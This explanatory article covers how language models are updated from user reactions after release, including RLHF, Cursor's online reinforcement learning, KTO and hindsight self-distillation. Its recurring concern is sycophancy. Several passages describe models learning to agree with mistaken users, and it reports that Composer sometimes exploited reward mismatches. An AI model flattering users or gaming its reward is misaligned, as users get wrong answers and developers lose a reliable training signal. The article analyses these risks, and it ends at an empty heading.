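# Continual learning from deployment in language models and the risk of training on user approval

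## From frozen models to models that learn from use

Continual learning from deployment means updating a language model after its release, based on what happens when people use it. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Most language models learn nothing from the people who talk to them. Developers train and test a model, release it in a fixed state, and replace it some months later. A few companies have begun to shorten that cycle, in one documented case to hours, and to train on the reactions of ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or an annoyed follow-up message. These signals are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they record only whether a user was pleased, which usually but not always means the user was helped. A model trained to please people may end up agreeing with them when they are wrong.

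### How a model gets its behaviour

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. Current models have billions of weights, which start random and are adjusted during training in many small steps. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint, which a developer can test, release or go back to later.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and code, and at every point the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant, since it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Post-training teaches it to answer, decline some requests and keep a certain tone. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which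 OpenAI brought to wide attention in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and human raters pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
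3. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Human raters play no part in this step.

The last step needs a brake. Raters compared only a limited range of answers, and outside that range the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Developers therefore keep a fixed copy of the language model from before the reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the new model for straying from it. Training then maximises

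average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, researchers sample many answers from the trained model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The logarithm is zero when the two models give an answer the same probability, and about 2.3 when training has made the answer ten times as likely. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. A high β keeps the model very close to the reference model, while a low β lets training raise the reward model's score with little constraint.

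The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the developer wants. The score stands in for the raters' preferences, which in turn stand in for good answers. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them. Goodhart's law is usually stated as: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If raters slightly favour longer answers, optimisation will pad answers well beyond a useful length. Sycophancy is the same failure with agreement in place of length, where the model agrees with or praises the user when the facts call for correction or qualification. The KL penalty limits how far such changes go, but it does not distinguish them from useful ones.

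All this normally happens before release. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 survey of the field by the news site Transformer, points out that a chat model's weights don't change when a user tells it that it did a good job. The main technical reason for keeping the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting. New knowledge goes into the same weights that hold the old, so training on something new can overwrite what was there. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large models. Developers reduce it by mixing old training data in with the new, or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer gives abuse as a second reason, since malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback.

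### Four things that people call learning from use

Products that "learn from you" do so in at least four ways, and only two of them change the model's weights. *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data company Snowflake, gives an example that can serve as a test case. A user asks a retailer's sales assistant, a language model with access to a database, how many orders the firm had in 2025. The assistant answers 11,450 instead of the correct 10,891 because it counted test orders. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes that the count looks too high.

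If the user explains in the same chat that rows labeled INTERNAL are tests, the explanation enters the context window, the text that the model can process at once, and the next answer can take it into account. The correction is lost when the chat ends, so a colleague who asks the same question later gets 11,450 again.

Snowflake's own solution is stored memory. A language model drafts a case file from the complaint and the log of what the assistant did, and flags the open question of whether the count should leave out certain channels. Someone who knows the data answers it and approves a rule, which the system saves as text. When a different user asks about orders from January through June 2026, the software finds the rule and places it in the context window, and the assistant correctly answers 5,451. Without the rule, it would have answered 5,734. The correction persists for everyone whose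 assistant searches that store, until someone deletes the entry. Consumer assistants that remember a user's name or job work on the same principle, as do the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session. The "Active Memory" that Meta introduced with its Muse Wonder models in October 2026 appears, from its description, to work the same way. Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it retains information across conversations and retrieves it when a task needs it.

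With periodic retraining, the thumbs-down goes into a large collection of other records. Weeks or months later, the developer trains a new version on them, tests it and releases it. Whatever that version learned affects everyone who uses it, including people at firms that have no INTERNAL channel. It probably won't learn the specific rule, because one complaint among millions has a slight effect at most. Anything it does learn from the complaint is likely to be general, perhaps a tendency to check for test data before counting. The developer can't delete what the model learned the way one deletes a note, and has to return to an earlier checkpoint or train again to remove it.

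Frequent weight updates run the same process in hours or days, using data from users of the current checkpoint to train the next. The thumbs-down becomes a low reward, and the update makes similar answers less likely for every user. The user wrote only that the number looked too high, which doesn't identify the error. Leaving out test orders would avoid the complaint next time, but giving lower or vaguer counts might too. In Snowflake's procedure, a person decided what was wrong with the answer before the system saved anything. With a weight update, the result depends on what many users reward on average.

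Periodic and frequent updating differ in degree. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes them by whether training and use are separate phases, and notes that when they are separate, testers examine the same fixed model that users later get. A company that ships a new checkpoint several times a day still formally has separate phases, but they are very short. "Continual learning" in the sense relevant to sycophancy covers any weight updates that continue after release, draw on a stream of new experience, and aim to keep earlier abilities intact.

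### Whether weight updates are necessary

The everyday argument for updating a model's weights is that frozen models frustrate their users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the examples of a coding assistant that finished training in January and has no information about a software library from March, and one that makes the same mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times. Stored memory can fix much of this, though, so these examples do little to show that the weights themselves need updating.

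In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a stronger argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies currently train their models on huge numbers of simulated tasks where a program can check success. Patel argues that these tasks must also be repeatable, so that a thousand copies of the model can attempt the same task in parallel from the same starting point. Coding tasks meet both conditions. Buying something on a shopping site is just as easy to check, but the site will block a thousand bots, and Patel thinks this is one underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding. Running a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected cannot be replayed, and the outcome may take months or years. Much of the information a model would need for such work appears only in deployment. By Patel's figures,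 30 to 50% of a company's computing power goes into serving users, and this does almost nothing to improve the model.

Patel's argument shows that deployment data are valuable, but it is less clear that current weight updates can extract the part he cares about most. He himself stresses that models need vastly more examples than people do to learn something in training. Court verdicts and election results are scarce compared with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and accepted edits, so a developer who starts updating from use today will find it far easier to learn from users' immediate reactions than from how things turned out.

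Patel gives a fair account of the view that a long enough context window makes learning from use unnecessary, but disagrees with it. On this view, if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model could be given six months of text in its window. The window this requires is not absurdly large. Transformer puts the longest windows in January 2026 at one to two million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. Someone whose working day comes to 30,000 tokens of text would fill two million in about 67 days, so six months of working days would need roughly four million.

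A model might not be able to make good use of so much text. Patel objects that the stored record grows with everything the model takes in, whereas people compress what they experience, which helps them generalise. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that performance can degrade when a model serves longer contexts than it saw in training. A 2026 forum essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, adds that learning within the context window probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights can form new ones. The essay reports an experiment in which Google researchers had models learn to translate two little-documented languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in context. Ordinary models lost the first language after learning the second. When the researchers added network layers whose weights update at different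 speeds during use, the models kept most of the first language, and with three such levels they nearly matched their performance on a single language. This is evidence that updating weights works better than relying on context alone, but only at small scale. The largest models in this line of work had a few billion parameters (weights), far fewer than leading commercial systems.

The same essay identifies a practical obstacle to giving each user a private set of weights. A server is cheap to run because it handles many people's requests together using one set of weights, and private sets would lose that saving. It is cheaper to compute an update once and share it widely, which means that some users' reactions change the model for all of them.

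Researchers disagree about how much continual learning matters, and Transformer has collected some of their views. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, regards the lack of it as a major bottleneck. Amodei said in August 2025 that it might prove easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without special effort, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Most of this dispute is about what general intelligence requires. A company doesn't need to resolve it before training on its users' reactions, since it only has to expect a better product.

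### Who updates weights from use in December 2026

In August 2022, Meta made an early attempt to train a chatbot on feedback from the public. It put BlenderBot 3 online as a demonstration, let visitors mark replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and collected the feedback as training data for later versions. This was periodic retraining, as is most of the learning from use that companies have documented since.

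The clearest exception is Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could ship a new checkpoint of its Composer model, trained on users' responses, as often as every five hours. It had used the technique before on Tab, its autocomplete model. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) describes a rewritten interface and a wider choice of models but does not mention training. The five-hour cycle was documented in spring 2026 and may no longer run. Cursor also retrains in the older way. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor's announcement, *Presentamos Grok 4.5*, says the training data included trillions of tokens of real exchanges between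 developers and coding agents, but does not mention using users' reactions as rewards.

The startup Trajectory adapts models with openly available weights to its customers' businesses and retrains them periodically on the failures that turn up in use. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) gives the example of Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. Trajectory's system collects the cases in which the assistant had to hand the conversation to a human and trains on them. By November Trajectory had raised another $45 million and opened its platform to the public, and UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, citing TechCrunch, names the legal-software firm Harvey and the finance firm Rogo among its users. Neither report specifies how often the retraining happens. Other startups avoid updating the large model's weights. Devotion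 AI Labs, which announced its founding team on 2 December 2026, instead trains a separate model to learn how a firm works and rewrite prompts before they reach the large one. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) gives the reason: the models that companies use still need the same guidance over and over, like new employees.

Public records show separate releases for the big chat assistants. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Developers can use user feedback in such releases, and the best-known case is a GPT-4o update in 2025. But a list of releases cannot show whether the models also change between them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stated in January that frontier models did not yet learn continually, but it also complained that developers disclose little about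 how often they update their models.

Claims that these products learn live mostly rest on vaguer evidence. CBS News reported that in July 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok had posted praise of Hitler, the company said millions of users on X let it "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", and Elon Musk called the chatbot "too eager to please". The company's statement could describe weights that update from user reactions, but it fits equally well with engineers reading embarrassing posts and changing the next training run by hand.

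## How user reactions become weight updates

Cursor has published the fullest account of a language model that learns from its users. Its coding model, Composer, repeats the same loop every few hours, and Jackson and colleagues describe one round.

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to its users, who ask it to write and change code.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond.
3. A data pipeline condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
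4. The training system works out how to change each weight so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more probable, and makes the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and starts producing the data for the next round.

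The third step largely determines what the model learns, because the training system uses only the rewards that step produces. Any mismatch between the reward and what the user meant therefore affects the weights, and Composer sometimes learned to exploit such mismatches. The tests in step five catch a bad update only if it damages something they measure.

Cursor also trains Composer on simulated coding tasks, which are cheaper and easier to control. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to reproduce the programmer, who gives vague instructions and changes direction halfway. Training on real interactions avoids that problem, but it depends on users responding quickly. In March 2026, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, which was fast enough for a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect slower reactions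 as coding agents take on longer jobs. A user who comes back after several hours gives fewer signals, but judges finished work.

Cursor checked the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no underlying rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these gains matter. Users could send fewer dissatisfied follow-ups because the code improved or because its faults became harder to notice. How often edits stay in the codebase is a more reliable measure, because programmers tend to replace code that fails, although edits that nobody rereads also stay.

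### The reward for an autocomplete suggestion

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, displays its guess at a programmer's next edit as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

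0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%. A model that maximises the reward will therefore show no suggestion when it puts that chance below 25%, even though it isn't told to estimate it. The developers chose this threshold, which sets how many interruptions they will tolerate for each useful suggestion. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

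A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, turns these rewards into a weight update. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. If *s* is the situation (here, the state of the code), *a* the action and π(*a* | *s*) the probability that the model gives to that action, then the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward *J* is

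∇*J* = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

The term ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of the action, and E means the average over situations and actions. The training system computes this change for each suggestion in the log, multiplies it by the reward, averages the results and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Accepted suggestions become more probable in similar situations and rejected ones become less probable, but a rejection is weighted only a third as heavily as an acceptance.

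The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. GitHub had earlier pursued the same goal in Copilot without changing the weights of its language model. According to Jain and colleagues, Copilot used a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and suppressed any suggestion that scored below 15%.

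### Fresh data and large batches

The formula holds only if the logged actions come from the model about to be updated, in which case the data are called on-policy. After a single update, the data are slightly out of date. If the old checkpoint often suggested renaming variables and the new one rarely does, the old log has many reactions to renaming and few to whatever replaced it. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting old examples, but the correction becomes less reliable as the two models diverge. A simpler solution is to release the new checkpoint and collect new reactions, which took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab. Jackson and colleagues add that training on stale data is more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped improving the reward.

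Even fresh reactions are noisy, so it takes many of them to learn whether a suggestion is worth showing. In Tab's simplified reward, a suggestion gets 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, it is worth showing, with an average reward of 0.05. But the standard deviation of a single reward is about 0.46, nine times the average. The standard error of the mean of *n* rewards is 0.46/√*n*, so it takes about 340 examples before the mean lies two standard errors above zero. If users accept the suggestion 26% of the time, the average reward falls to 0.01 and the number of examples needed rises to about 7,700. A coding model has to learn about many kinds of suggestion at once, which helps explain why Composer needs billions of tokens per cycle.

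Some of the noise comes from how developers define a reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of the Tab system. The reproduction records a rejection if the user makes some other edit first or does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if they are still considering the suggestion.

Errors of this kind largely average out in large batches because they are as likely to affect one suggestion as another, but errors that most users share do not. If programmers generally prefer to hear that their code is fine, a larger batch only measures that preference more precisely.

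### Predicting a reaction

Chat messages rarely get a response as clear as a press of the Tab key, and most get no rating at all. One solution is to train a classifier that predicts how users would react, and use its prediction as a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its assistant can attach to a message. If *s* is 1 when a message received a heart and 0 when it did not, and *p* is the classifier's prediction, training minimises the average of

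−[ *s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*) ]

This quantity, called cross-entropy, is small when the classifier was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Reactions this rare are a poor basis for comparing models directly. If two equally good versions each answered a million prompts, each would get about 1,000 hearts, and their totals would often differ by dozens just by chance.

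Meta then combined the prediction with two reward models that it had trained on the judgements of paid annotators:

0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × predicted heart

The team tried values of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for *w*. Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training updated the model's weights to favor the highest-scoring answer, subject to the usual KL penalty.

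A classifier can score answers that no user has seen, so training does not have to wait for reactions. However, training then optimises a prediction of user reactions, which are themselves only a proxy. The labels are also crude, because a message without a heart counts as 0 whether the user disliked it or never uses emojis. The classifier tended to give low scores to justified refusals, which rarely receive hearts. Filtering the data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

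### Learning from single thumbs

Ordinary RLHF needs a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a training method for such unpaired ratings. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs no separate reward model. For each rated answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it computes

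*r* = log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ]

where π_ref is the reference model. This is the same logarithm that the KL penalty averages, here for a single answer. The method then compares *r* with a reference point *z*₀, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model in general, and gives the example a value:

- for a thumbs-up, λ_D · σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))
- for a thumbs-down, λ_U · σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

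Here σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*), the curve that also turns reward-model scores into probabilities, and β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off. Training maximises the average value, which it can do by making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable, both relative to *z*₀. The two λ weights correct for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ_D times the number of thumbs-up is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of thumbs-down. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs-down.

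To estimate *z*₀ with little compute, the method pairs each answer with a different prompt from the same batch and measures how much more probable training has made the answer after that prompt. A stock phrase that has become more probable after every prompt raises *z*₀ along with *r*, so it gains little. This helps guard against some crude tricks, but it is probably less effective against sycophancy, because agreeing with what a user has just claimed depends on the prompt and would hardly show up in the mismatched pairs.

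KTO also filters noise. Because the curve σ flattens at both ends, an example has little influence when *r* is far from *z*₀. With β at 0.1, an answer 50 units from *z*₀ on the logarithmic scale has about one thirty-eighth of the influence of an answer at *z*₀. A mistaken thumbs-up therefore has little effect if the rest of the data has made the answer very improbable. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the same filter can discard examples that are correct but hard to learn. The filter also has no effect at the start of training, when the model still equals its reference model and every *r* is zero, so it can suppress an example only after other examples have changed the model.

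"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that when users disagree about two answers to the same prompt, KTO with equal λ weights shifts probability toward the answer that the majority prefers. This is sensible if the minority clicked carelessly. But if the majority preferred the flattering answer, the method treats the users who wanted a correction as noise.

In experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of answers. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. This shows that single ratings can carry enough information to train on. But the ratings came from curated research datasets, mostly by splitting each pair into one good and one bad answer, and such data is cleaner than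 clicks from a product's users.

### Learning from the next message

A user's follow-up message can contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, including which part of an answer was wrong and what the user wanted instead. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on these messages without a reward model or any ratings. A model can often correct its answer once it has the user's reply, so their method trains the model to give that kind of answer the first time. They call this self-distillation, because distillation normally means training one model to imitate another, and here the model learns to imitate how it would answer if it had already seen the user's reply.

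The method first divides a conversation into triples (*x*, *y*, *o*). The history *x* is everything up to and including the user's latest request, *y* is the model's response, and *o* is the user's next message. A conversation with five user messages yields four triples. For each token *y_i* of the response, the method computes two probabilities with the same weights:

- π(*y_i* | *x*, *y_<i*), the probability of the token given the history and the earlier part of the response. This is the original policy.
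- π(*y_i* | *x*, *o*, *y_<i*), the probability of the same token when the prompt also contains the follow-up, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. This is the hindsight policy.

The model does not write a new answer. It only scores the old one twice. The logarithm of the ratio is the token's advantage:

*A_i* = log [ π(*y_i* | *x*, *o*, *y_<i*) / π(*y_i* | *x*, *y_<i*) ]

A negative advantage means the token became less probable once the model was given the user's follow-up. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative advantages, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole email.

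This advantage follows from the aim of matching the hindsight policy. At each position, training minimises the KL divergence of the original policy from the hindsight policy, which it treats as a fixed target. The logarithm that this divergence averages, log(original / hindsight), is −*A_i*, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average advantage. The gradient of the divergence is

−E[ *A_i* · ∇ log π(*y_i* | *x*, *y_<i*) ]

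A second term arises because *A_i* depends on the weights, but it averages to zero. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the update has the same form as the one for Tab, except that the advantage replaces the reward and has a separate value for each token.

#### A justified complaint and a mistaken one

Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. It was not, since a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Suppose also that the model is undecided and begins its answer with "Yes" or "No" with a probability of 0.5 each. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

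In the first case the model answers "Yes", and the user objects that 1900 is not divisible by 400. With this message in the prompt, the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The advantage is log(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.3, so the update makes "Yes" less probable. Since the probabilities must add up to one, "No" becomes more probable for the next person who asks.

In the second case the model answers "No", and the user objects that 1900 is divisible by four and so must have been a leap year. If the model accepts the objection, the probability of "No" falls to 0.05. The advantage is again −2.3, but this time the update pushes the model toward the wrong answer. If the model rejects the objection and the probability falls only to 0.45, the advantage is −0.11 and the update does little harm.

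The calculation doesn't check whether the user's complaint is correct. The advantage measures how much the user's message changes the model's predictions, so a mistaken complaint does more damage when the model defers more readily. If the model gives in too easily within a conversation, training will build that weakness into its weights, where it affects people who never complained. The hindsight prompt may make this worse because it includes an instruction to let the user's message guide the answer.

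Satisfied users may not offset mistaken objections. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the advantages are close to zero when a follow-up has nothing to do with the response, as when someone receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4. This protects the model from random changes of subject. But many people who get a correct answer also move on, so they have almost no effect on training. If 30 of 100 users wrongly object to "No" and the other 70 change the subject, the average advantage in the example is about −0.7, even though most users had no complaint.

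The researchers did not test the method with mistaken or hostile users. They warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading responses, that users could exploit the updates to steer a model toward unsafe behaviour, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest that the hindsight prompt could include principles for interpreting feedback. An obvious one would be to check a user's claim before accepting it, but they did not test any such principle.

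The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the method, which clarifies what it optimises. Under two idealised assumptions, the expected advantage equals the reward that the user privately assigns to the response, minus a normalising term. The assumptions are that users choose their next message according to that private reward, and that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule, treating the message as evidence about which response was given. The second assumption fits complaints badly. Taken literally, a complaint is evidence that the response was bad, so Bayes' rule would make the bad response more probable. Even if the argument holds, the method maximises the user's satisfaction, and a user who wrongly believes that 1900 was a leap year is more satisfied when the model agrees.

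#### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their main runs used 14,000 conversations (about 50,000 triples) from a subset that other researchers had selected because the users expressed some reaction. A second run used 14,000 conversations picked at random. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

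| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent on the selected data, and mostly disappear on random conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. The training data was off-policy, meaning that other models had written the responses. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those responses cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' follow-ups. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user pressures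 it to change.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on interactions with one simulated user, a language model playing someone who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge model rated the trained model above the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted. The researchers instructed the judge to consider only style and ignore factual correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affected accuracy.

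Cursor uses a related technique in which the hindsight comes from the developer instead of the user. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, explains that a single task can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a reward at the end gives little indication of where the model went wrong. If Composer tries to call a tool that does not exist, the training system inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point. It then moves the model's probabilities for that one turn toward those the model has with the reminder. A mistaken user cannot corrupt the hint, but the method can correct only faults that the developer has thought to look for.

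### How much of the feedback is usable

Two research groups reached opposite conclusions about how useful natural feedback is for improving models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations for feedback. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. With their improved prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

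Praise is also an ambiguous signal, because it can reward opposite behaviour depending on who uses the product. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, where people mostly pursued everyday tasks, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

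Liu and colleagues then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models with KTO on the reactions they had detected. Mistral improved. Vicuna stayed about level on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 25 on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. The detector missed or misread many reactions, so these results reflect the labels as much as KTO. The researchers also tried using the text of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without the complaint, and trained the models on those answers. For Vicuna, including the complaints raised the MT-Bench score from 6.4 to 6.9 on WildChat data but lowered the WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. They suggest this may be because WildBench requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows precise instructions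 less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation fails to show this. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted errors without feedback and 96% with it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%. On 1,000 cases of real user feedback, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

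The researchers then took the real cases in which only the version with feedback had addressed the user's point, and had a stronger Gemini model choose between the versions with and without feedback. It preferred the version with feedback in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. A model that cannot find an error unaided is also worse at noticing when another answer has fixed it. These preference rates cast doubt on earlier negative results that relied on a language model as judge, and they matter for any developer who uses one to test a new checkpoint.

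The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers without updating any weights, so their results show that the feedback contains information. Liu and colleagues show how much of that information training can lose. Neither study shows how often users are right. The feedback on the planted errors was correct by design. In the real conversations, a revision counted as a success if it did what the user asked, even if the user's correction was mistaken. The automatic grader also agreed with human annotators much less on the real conversations, at 0.24 compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

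Even correct feedback may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe, then adds that it should be vegan. Before their experiment, they had a model judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% passed. A human who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the model's decisions. A system that updates shared weights from unsorted follow-ups would also train on the rest, and everyone who asked for pasta would become a little more likely to get a vegan recipe.

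## Ratings and consequences as training signals

Most user signals arrive before an answer has had much effect. Someone who gives a recipe a thumbs-up has usually not cooked it yet, and someone who accepts a code edit may not have run the program. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) call such judgements human prejudgement, because a person decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They think prejudgement limits what a system can learn. If raters fail to recognise a good strategy, training steers the system away from it.

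"Welcome to the Era of Experience" favors grounded rewards, which come from the environment after the system has acted. A language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and a health assistant from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. AlphaProof already learns this way in mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert who approves of the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake.

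A single grounded measure makes a poor goal for a general assistant, since users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward function that a neural network computes from the system's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

reward = *w*₁ · heart rate score + *w*₂ · sleep score + *w*₃ · step count

The assistant learns to raise this reward, while the user's feedback slowly adjusts the weights *w*, which are three coefficients separate from the assistant's own weights. This is called bi-level optimisation, with user satisfaction as the top-level goal and the measured quantities as the lower-level goal. A flattering answer therefore gets no direct reward, because the user's feedback changes how much each measure counts and does not score the answer itself.

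The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and user satisfaction still determines what the system is rewarded for. If users report how they feel today, the top level may give more weight to step counts, which are easy to raise, than to heart rate, which improves slowly. Silver and Sutton also list "likes" as a grounded quantity, alongside profit, exam results and climate metrics. Likes come from the environment, but they are also the kind of quick approval that Silver and Sutton want to get away from.

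### Foresight value and hindsight value

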